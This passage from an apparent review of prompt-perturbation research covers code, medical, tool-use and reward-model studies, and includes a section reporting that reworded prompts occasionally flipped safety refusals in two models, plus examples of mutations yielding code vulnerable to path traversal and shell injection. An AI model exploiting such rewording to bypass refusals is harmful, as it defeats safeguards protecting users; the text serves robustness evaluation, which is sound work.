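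*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) does this with groups of similar inputs, each with its own correct label. A model is "contrast consistent" on a group $C(x)$ only if it gets every member right:

$$\hat y(x')=y'\quad\text{for all }(x',y')\in C(x)$$

A program that always answers 21 fails as soon as the group contains one version with a different answer.

### Changing "max" to "min"

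In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested whether models detect such changes in 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They first removed the worked examples and constraints because these might have contradicted the edits. They then applied up to ten successive edits of one kind: deleting words, swapping a decisive word (such as "max" for "min"), or replacing an ordinary noun with obscure jargon. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the swaps and the jargon.

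Each problem came with the name of the function to write, which often gives away the task. The researchers therefore ran every test twice, once with the original name and once with the neutral name "solved". They checked the resulting code against the tests for the original, unedited problem:

| Edit | Passes original tests, name visible | Passes original tests, name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 85% | 65% |
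| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Swapped decisive word | 46% | 34% |

After a swap, passing the old tests usually means that the model solved the old problem. The models passed in 46% of cases, and Ismailov and Asanova conclude that they adapted in the other 54%. But failing the old tests doesn't show that the code solves the new problem, and the models also failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any edits. The 46% pools results from up to ten cumulative swaps. By the tenth, most of the standard models passed less than 30% of the time.

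The figure with function names hidden is probably the fairer measure of how often models ignore swaps. If the function's name still refers to a maximum while the description asks for a minimum, the prompt contradicts itself, and a model that follows the name is not clearly wrong.

The deletion test included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the name visible, all three passed at least 80% of the time at every step, about as often as with the full text. Ismailov and Asanova say that 90% of the prompt was gone by the end, but they also say that each step deleted 10% of the remaining words, which would leave about 35% of the prompt after ten deletions ($0.9^{10}$). They call the high pass rate over-robustness, though guessing a missing task from a descriptive name seems reasonable when the model has to return code and can't ask a question.

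The jargon results are the hardest to interpret. One task is to count the segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. When "characters" became "phonemes" or "morphemes", every model still split the text at spaces, and it's unclear what else a sensible programmer would do.

Three reasoning models (o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were tested only on the jargon and swap edits, with the name hidden. After jargon edits, they passed the original tests 4.0 percentage points more often than the standard models. After swaps, the difference was 1.6 points, which could be chance. Reasoning helped models recover from typos in earlier experiments, but here it didn't make them more likely to detect that the task had changed.

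### When removing detail helps

A deleted requirement may leave the correct answer undetermined, so such an edit fits neither an invariance test nor a directional one. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, studied these edits with ten models on HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. GPT-5-mini wrote the edited prompts, and the researchers ran the generated code on the original tests. The table shows the average change in the share of problems solved, in percentage points:

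| Edit | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typos and formatting noise | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between HumanEval and LiveCodeBench to redundancy. A HumanEval problem is a short description, sometimes with an example. LiveCodeBench problems add constraints, input formats and several worked examples, so a fact deleted from one part of the prompt often still appears in another.

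This is plausible, but scores on LiveCodeBench also had less room to fall, since the models solved between 7% and 53% of the original problems. When a requirement was missing, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.3% to 86.6% on HumanEval and from 52.5% to 48.5% on LiveCodeBench. The losses were 9.7 and 4.0 points, but as shares of the original scores they were much closer, at 10% and 8%.

The average losses on LiveCodeBench are small partly because the edits fixed some solutions while breaking others. Removing a requirement broke an average of 38.7 solutions per model and fixed 29.4. In one fixed case, the task was to find the shortest trip through a network of cities. The correct formula subtracts the longest path between two cities from twice the total road length, but the model subtracted the longest single road. It used the right formula once the prompt no longer said that road lengths could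 reach $10^9$.

Akli and colleagues argue that certain words and constraints act as retrieval cues, prompting the model to reuse a memorised solution that doesn't fit. They read the 54 solutions that Claude Sonnet 4 got right only after a line was deleted from the prompt. In 39% of these cases, they concluded that the deleted line had led the model to write code that read the input in the wrong format, and in 35%, to use the wrong algorithm.

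Akli and colleagues' main evidence against coincidence is that 47 problems improved in at least two models and got worse in none. Chance could account for much of this. If each model's improvements had fallen on problems at random, about 31 problems would have improved in two or more models after a deletion, and about 58 after vaguer wording. The actual numbers were 27 and 69, before excluding problems that got worse in another model. Deletions changed the outcome on 6.5% of LiveCodeBench problems, about the same share as Zahran and colleagues saw on other tasks from changing only the date in the prompt. The retrieval-cue explanation is therefore a hypothesis, as Akli and colleagues acknowledge, and repeated runs of the original prompts would be a good first test of it.

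### Changed numbers and conditions

In mathematics, a tester can change a problem and calculate the new answer. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made two altered versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. Both versions have new answers, but the "simple" one needs the same method as the original, while the "hard" one needs a different method. o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%.

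The simple versions show that these models mostly weren't reciting memorised answers. The hard versions are harder problems, so the losses on them don't measure inattention alone. This is the main difference from surface mutation, which keeps the task the same and only makes the text harder to read.

To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods or assumptions. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the others. Only a third of the possible orders put the middle person second, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version wrong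 in 10 of 20 attempts, and about three of those errors came from treating the new condition as the old one.

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They translate logic problems into formal notation, change one operator (for example, "left of" to "right of"), and use a solver to check whether the answer changes. A language model then rewrites the sentence to match. The same kind of edit can therefore serve as an invariance test or a directional one. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and how often the model gave the old answer when it should have changed:

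| Model and dataset | Answer stays the same | Answer changes | Old answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, FOLIO | +3.6 | −23.3 | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, FOLIO | −0.1 | −22.7 | 15.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Deduction | +2.8 | −13.0 | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, Deduction | −0.7 | −0.3 | 3.4% |

An invariance test on FOLIO, a set of first-order logic problems, would have revealed almost no faults in either model. On Deduction, which asks about the order of objects, the much smaller Qwen model handled both kinds of edit well. The old-answer rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because FOLIO has only a few possible answers and a model that reasons badly will sometimes give the old one anyway.

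Some edits leave a problem with no correct answer. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) deletes the question from mathematics problems and finds that some models still often give the original answer. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), Golsefid made school arithmetic problems unanswerable in five ways. Four models flagged 92% to 95% of the problems with missing information. But o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged only 7% to 8% of those with an impossible premise, and otherwise usually calculated a number. Typos barely affected o4-mini or Gemini. The prompt asked for a final numerical answer, which may have made the models less likely to flag unanswerable problems.

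### Reporting two error rates

Both kinds of test can start from the same prompt:

| Version | Correct answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| A busy doctor sees 7 patients an hour | 21 | – |
| A busy doctro sees 7 patients an hour | 21 | Any other answer: the typo confused the model |
| A busy doctor sees 9 patients an hour | 27 | 21: the model ignored the change |
| A busy doctro sees 9 patients an hour | 27 | 21: the model ignored the change while coping with the typo |

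Let $x$ be an original prompt with answer $y$, $x'$ a misspelled copy, and $x^\dagger$ a copy whose correct answer is $y^\dagger$. Among the originals that the model answers correctly, the two error rates are

$$E_{\text{inv}}=P\big(\hat y(x')\neq y\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad E_{\text{dir}}=P\big(\hat y(x^\dagger)\neq y^\dagger\big)$$

It also helps to report how often the model gives the old answer $y$ to $x^\dagger$, because $E_{\text{dir}}$ includes ordinary mistakes. For free-form numerical answers, repeating the old answer, 21, is fairly specific evidence that the model missed the edit.

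Suppose two models each solve 800 original prompts:

| Model | Errors after typos | Errors after a changed number | Old answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 (2%) | 200 (25%) | 180 |
| B | 64 (8%) | 72 (9%) | 8 |

An invariance benchmark would rank A first, but B is more reliable if users' prompts contain both typos and unfamiliar numbers. B gets all three versions right for at least 83% of these prompts, even if its two sets of errors never overlap, while A does so for at most 75%. Evaluations should report the two rates separately because their relative importance depends on how the model is used.

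As controls for this comparison, the tester should choose new numbers that keep the arithmetic about equally difficult and should also rerun the original prompts. Some prompts selected because the model got them right once will fail on a rerun by chance, so the tester should report the rerun error rate with the other two.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that score how well a caption fits an image. It reports how much the score changes when the caption is paraphrased, and how often the true caption outscores one with a wrong object, colour or number.

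### Does training for tolerance make models less attentive?

Results on image classifiers give some reason for concern. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small distortions were more likely to miss changes that altered an image's true class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that this weakness grew when classifiers were trained to resist larger distortions.

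Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested the same idea on text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on the inference task MNLI and attacked them with synonyms and antonyms. A synonym attack succeeds if the prediction changes, while an antonym attack succeeds if it doesn't:

| Training of BERT | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% |
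| Random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Synonyms found by attack (A2T) | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made BERT much more robust to synonym substitutions but somewhat more vulnerable to antonym substitutions. For RoBERTa, it raised the antonym attack's success rate from 55.9% to 67.2%. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since A2T gave BERT a smaller gain against synonyms without making it more vulnerable to antonyms. SAFER also made the models more vulnerable to added or removed negations on Quora questions, but not significantly so on MNLI.

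The last row is Chen and colleagues' own method. For each text, it compares the distance $d$ between the model's internal representations of the original $x$ and a synonym version $x_s$ with the distance to an antonym version $x_a$. It then adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\max\big(0,\;d(x,x_s)+m-d(x,x_a)\big)$$

The penalty is zero once the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin $m$. This teaches the model which changes matter, whereas synonym training alone teaches it only to ignore changes. The antonym results are approximate because an antonym doesn't always change the correct label.

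None of these experiments trained a language model on typos. Typos may be less risky, because a model can learn to read "doctro" as "doctor" without learning to ignore a change from 7 to 9. The risk is greater if the training data also includes random digit changes, or typos that turn "now" into "not", while keeping the old answer. Protecting digits and words like "now" from mutation, and adding examples with changed numbers and new answers, should reduce the risk, but only a directional test before and after training would show whether it did.

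## Failures in code, health advice, tool use and refusals

Sensitivity to small prompt edits matters more when a model writes a program, advises a patient, operates other software or decides whether to refuse a request, because errors in these tasks can cause harm that a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test does not. Sensitivity is also harder to measure in these tasks, because a response can be right in one respect and wrong in another, such as a program that does everything the user asked but is insecure.

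### Code that works but isn't secure

Earlier research on mutated coding prompts tested only whether the generated code still worked. Sternfeld and colleagues describe two of the main test suites. ReCode, from 2023, has more than 30 meaning-preserving edits to function names, task descriptions, syntax and formatting, and early code models such as CodeGen and InCoder were sensitive to them. NLPerturbator has 18 categories of edits, from keyboard typos to paraphrased sentences. These are based on a survey of practitioners, so they are more likely to be realistic than most, and they lowered performance on HumanEval by up to 21.2%.

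Sternfeld and colleagues wanted to know whether mutations also affect security. They used CWEval, a benchmark that runs two tests on each program, one for whether it does its job and one for a particular known weakness. Both are necessary, because a program that does nothing has no weaknesses. They made 18 mutations of every token, as described earlier, in tasks covering five programming languages. The table shows how often three code models passed with the original prompts. The first figure is the percentage of programs that worked, and the second is the percentage that were also secure:

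| Model | C | C++ | Go | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 70B | 15 / 10 | 41 / 19 | 40 / 14 | 49 / 26 | 76 / 40 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 50 / 22 | 54 / 22 | 37 / 16 | 65 / 39 | 83 / 39 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 62 / 33 | 71 / 52 | 63 / 39 | 61 / 44 | 88 / 56 |

Even the best model, Qwen3-Coder, wrote working but insecure code for about a third of the Python tasks when given the original prompts, so mutations add to an existing problem.

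One Python task is to write a function that unpacks an archive into a given folder. File names inside an archive can point to places outside that folder, so a safe function checks each name first. DeepSeek-Coder's program included this check when the prompt was intact. When a capital V replaced the comma after "otherwise" ("otherwiseV"), the new program lacked the check, so a malicious archive could have written files elsewhere on the computer. The prompt doesn't require the check, which may be why such a small edit could remove it.

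A C++ task asks for code that lists the contents of a folder the user names. Changing "path" to "LotY" in the prompt led Qwen3-Coder to write code that pastes the folder's name into a shell command, which would let a malicious user run other commands. Sternfeld and colleagues attribute this to the loss of a cue that the name can't be trusted. But the mutated prompt still calls the folder "user-provided" twice, so this can't be the whole explanation.

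Edits in the middle of the prompt did the most harm on average, but some individual positions were very sensitive. In two prompts that the researchers examined closely, at least 70% of the mutations at certain parameter names and values in worked examples changed the outcome.

Some of these mutations improved the code. One Python task was to build a web address from a user ID, and Qwen3-Coder's original program accepted any ID. Mutating the words "user ID" or the sample ID often led the model to add a check that the ID contained only letters and digits. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on its training data when an essential part of the prompt is damaged, but they didn't test this explanation. Overall, mutations did more harm than good, especially to CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder.

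Mutating the worked examples also creates a validity problem. If an edit changes the expected output in an example, the prompt specifies different behaviour, but the tests still require the original. Some failures to produce working code are therefore caused by the edit rather than by a weakness in the model. This objection is weaker for security, since a garbled example is no reason to leave out a security check. The edits can also be unrealistic, since a programmer is unlikely to type a capital V instead of a comma.

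Chance explains little of the effect. Three runs of each original prompt gave differing test results in only 2 of 324 cases. Overall results were similar when the researchers turned on random sampling, generated ten programs per prompt, and counted a mutation only if it changed the success rate by a statistically significant amount. Single-letter changes did about as much damage as replacing whole tokens. Larger models weren't consistently more robust. Mutations affected gpt-oss 120B more than Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, although in three of the five languages the smaller model produced fewer secure programs to begin with, so it had fewer to lose.

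### Predicting insecure code from hidden states

Sternfeld and colleagues also tried to predict the outcome before the model wrote any code. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The probes had an average AUC of about 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The probes did better on weaknesses in handling untrusted input (0.753) than on unsafe settings such as a weak encryption algorithm (0.674). In the researchers' explanation, a check on the input changes the program's structure, so the model has to plan it early, while the choice of algorithm may be a single word that the model picks only when it reaches that point. Two exceptions fit this explanation. The probes did relatively well on one kind of weak encryption whose repair takes several statements (0.761), and poorly on one input weakness whose repair takes only a local change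 (0.640).

The evidence for the difference is weaker than its p-value of 0.009 suggests. Each group contains only nine weaknesses, and the researchers sorted them by hand, apparently after seeing which ones scored high. They also trained a separate probe for each model, language and weakness, and tested each one on further mutations of the same tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a probe works on a new task, which a developer would need it to do.

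### Patient messages with typos and extra spaces

Health questions show why researchers must separate surface edits from changes in content or tone. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4 and a specialised medical model, on altered versions of about 200 patient messages. Some messages came from a Reddit forum and others from cancer cases written by GPT-4. The models had to say whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or receive a resource such as a lab test (MIT News, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*). Clinicians' answers served as the reference.

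The table shows average differences from the unaltered messages on the question about managing at home, in percentage points:

| Edit | Kind of change | Changed recommendation | Shift towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | Tone | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | Tone | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | Content | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Gender removed | Content | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Typos | Surface | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) |
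| Exclamation marks | Surface, arguably tone | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra spaces | Surface | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Typos changed the advice about as often as removing the patient's gender did, but they did not clearly shift it towards less care on this question. They did, however, reduce recommendations for a visit by 1.9 points. Extra spaces shifted the advice on this question towards less care by as much as removing gender did.

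The added spaces therefore work as a placebo edit. Gourabathina and colleagues ask whether any change to the text might produce the differences that earlier research linked to demographic cues. These figures suggest that this might be true of removing gender. Colourful language had a clearly larger effect. Averages can also hide unequal effects on patients, since the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men after spaces were added.

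MIT News reports that all nine edits increased suggestions to self-manage by 7 to 9 percent. That range is closer to the rate at which recommendations changed in either direction than to the shift towards less care, which was between 1.0 and 6.5 points for the seven edits in the table.

Simple rules produced the typos, spaces and punctuation, so these changes are unlikely to have altered the medical facts. A small language model rewrote the tone, which is more likely to have altered them. A more dramatic description may suggest a worse symptom, and a doctor might reasonably respond differently. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) addresses this objection by giving altered cases to clinicians as well as models. When gender or style varied but the clinical content stayed the same, the models changed their treatment recommendations more than the clinicians did. This makes it more reasonable to call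 the sensitivity to tone a fault, but the test didn't include typos.

The typos and spaces are supposed to imitate the writing of patients with limited English or little experience with technology. Nobody collected them from such patients, so they show what might happen to these groups but not how often it happens.

### Everyday words and false claims

A newer benchmark, *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026), uses two kinds of prompt change, neither involving typos. The first is a word-level mutation that replaces medical terms with everyday equivalents from a published vocabulary. The second adds context by placing a false health claim before the question, with a note that the evidence doesn't support it. Zhao and Yang tested four small models on 100 questions from each of three datasets and scored the answers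 by exact match with the answer key.

Everyday words lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points and false claims by 7.2. The drop in accuracy is too small to interpret, because each model lost a net zero to eight correct answers out of 300, and a few answers can change by chance.

The loss from false claims is more convincing, though not as uniform as Zhao and Yang suggest. They say the confidence intervals with and without false claims don't overlap, but their results show this only for Mistral 7B. Comparing each model's answers to the same question with and without the false claim would be a better test. The largest loss, 19 points for Qwen2.5 7B, came from classifying tweets' attitudes to vaccines. An anti-vaccine claim directly before a pro-vaccine tweet may have made it unclear which text to classify.

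Everyday vocabulary can still cause errors on particular questions. In one exam question, replacing the names of blood tests with everyday terms changed two models' answers from right to wrong, possibly because the new wording no longer matched the answer options. Patients do use such terms, but they don't usually supply a list of options, so part of this failure is due to the exam format.

### Wrong tool calls

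A model can operate other software by writing a tool call, which names a function and supplies its arguments. In one incident reported to the developers of LlamaIndex, a framework for building AI agents, a user's typo ended up in the name of a tool and crashed the program meant to run it. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) cite reports like this in *AgentRobustBench* to justify making 22 kinds of change to 199 tasks from older benchmarks. A program, rather than a language model, checks each model's call against the correct one.

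The tests covered 21 models, nearly all open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Adding duplicate or similar tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points. Misleading tool names and descriptions lowered it by about 40 points, and error messages after the first call lowered it by about 30.

The low figure for text changes hides the effect of typos, because it also averages in three kinds of paraphrase that mostly did little harm. The table shows the points lost by four of the models:

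| Model | Clean accuracy | Typos in request | Paraphrased request | Paraphrased tool description | Paraphrased argument description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.9% | 9.0 | 8.5 | −1.0 (a gain) | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.4% | 10.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 (a gain) |
| LoopTool 8B | 71.4% | 13.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.8% | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 (a gain) | −0.5 (a gain) |

Typos lowered the accuracy of all 21 models, by 7.7 points on average. Larger size didn't reduce the loss, since the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 lost 8.5, 10.6 and 10.1 points.

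To check that typos didn't change the correct tool call, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 50 random pairs of original and misspelled text. It rated each pair from 1 to 5, with 2 or less meaning that the intent had shifted or broken. The pairs averaged 4.94, and none scored 2 or less. One pair scored 3 because typos had turned names into "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith", which made the arguments ambiguous. If a model copies a misspelled name into its call, the argument won't match the answer key, and a real booking system might not find the person either.

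A sample of 50 is small. By the calculation used earlier for 300 successes in a row, finding no invalid pairs among 50 is compatible with an invalid rate of up to 5.8%, which isn't far below the average loss of 7.7 points. Checking the prompts on which models failed would be more informative, as explained earlier.

The large losses from misleading tool names call for even more caution, because the most harmful changes in that group also change which call is correct. For the question "What is the capital of Brazil?", one change adds a tool called `cou_info.cap` alongside the original `country_info.capital`, and only a call to the new tool counts as correct. Zhou and colleagues describe choosing the original as name bias, but that choice seems sensible unless the descriptions give a clear reason to prefer the abbreviated tool. Three of the group's other changes lowered o4-mini's score by between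 10 and 16 points, compared with an average of 33 for the whole group.

Runtime errors aren't prompt mutations, and the way the benchmark scores them is debatable. It gives credit only if the model retries the correct call, but after an error message about invalid or expired login details, it might be better for the model to tell the user.

The typos are imitations written by GPT-4o-mini, because stronger models tended to correct the text or refuse to damage it. Its instructions specified two to four typos, but one short request for a landscape architect contains five. Zhou and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter model on altered tasks. Typos lowered its score by 4.0 points, compared with 7.5 for the same model trained on clean tasks and 8.5 for a version trained on a mixture of both. These results are not clear evidence that the training helped with typos, although it did reduce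 the losses from misleading names and runtime errors.

### Do edits change refusals?

A model that refuses a harmful request should also refuse the same request in different words. Moshood and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with 97 requests from a safety benchmark. Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. The researchers checked the apparent failures by hand and confirmed 19.

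Edits that preserve meaning can therefore change a refusal, but in this test they rarely did. The models received about 3,400 mutated prompts whose originals they had refused, so the 19 cases amount to roughly 0.6%. They involved 11 of the 167 combinations of model and request, or 6.6%. This rate is more than ten times higher because each request had an average of about 20 mutated versions, and a combination counted if any one of them failed. The 0.6% rate applies to a typical attempt, so the 6.6% rate is more useful for judging what a persistent user might find.

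Moshood and colleagues also compared the results with the models' system cards, the documents in which developers describe how a model should behave. They found counterexamples to six of the nine claims about refusal that their prompts could test. This proportion is much higher than the 0.6% because a single confirmed case was enough to contradict a claim and could contradict several. The three researchers agreed only moderately on which claims a refusal test could assess.

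These prompts aren't a good sample of what users type. Programs generated them, and the filters described earlier kept many confusing prompts but removed those that differed from the original only by a small typo. The results therefore concern consistency across rewording and provide almost no evidence about ordinary typos.

### Quality of open-ended answers

Most questions to a chatbot have neither a single correct answer nor a clear reason for refusal. In *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) score answers to such questions with a reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who built AdvGLUE.) Their method, TREvaL, uses 1,000 questions chosen to invite long answers. It misspells words, swaps neighbouring words or substitutes synonyms, at rates of 10%, 20% and 33%.

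Misspelling caused nearly all the damage. For the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, it lowered the reward score by 4.7%, 12.1% and 21.5% at the three rates. At the highest rate, swapping words lowered the score by only 1.9% and synonyms by 2.7%. But the misspellings were severe. In the example for the highest rate, "meaning" becomes "cmemaningc" and nearly all the other words are misspelled too. Users make all three kinds of error, but seldom this many at once.

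Wang and colleagues conclude that models tend to become less robust as developers fine-tune them to follow instructions and match human preferences, and the published version of their paper (2025) keeps this conclusion. The conclusion depends heavily on their use of the drop rate, which divides the loss in score by the original score.

A drop rate suits accuracy, where zero means no correct answers, but not reward-model scores, whose zero point is arbitrary. Reward models learn from comparisons between responses, so only differences between their scores are meaningful. Under the heaviest misspelling, the original Llama 7B fell from 22.6 to 15.7 (31%), while the 70-billion-parameter chat model fell from 63.6 to 49.9 (22%). If every score were 50 points higher, the same losses would be 10% and 12%, and the chat model would have the larger drop rate.

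The reward model also reads the misspelled question, so a lower score may mean that it had trouble with the question, even if the answer was just as good. In *Reward Auditor* (2025), 21 of 26 reward models failed a test of whether their preferences held up under altered prompts and responses. However, changes in the style of the response were a bigger problem than noise in the prompt. Giving the reward model the original question with both answers would remove this source of error, and reporting the loss in points would avoid the arbitrary zero.
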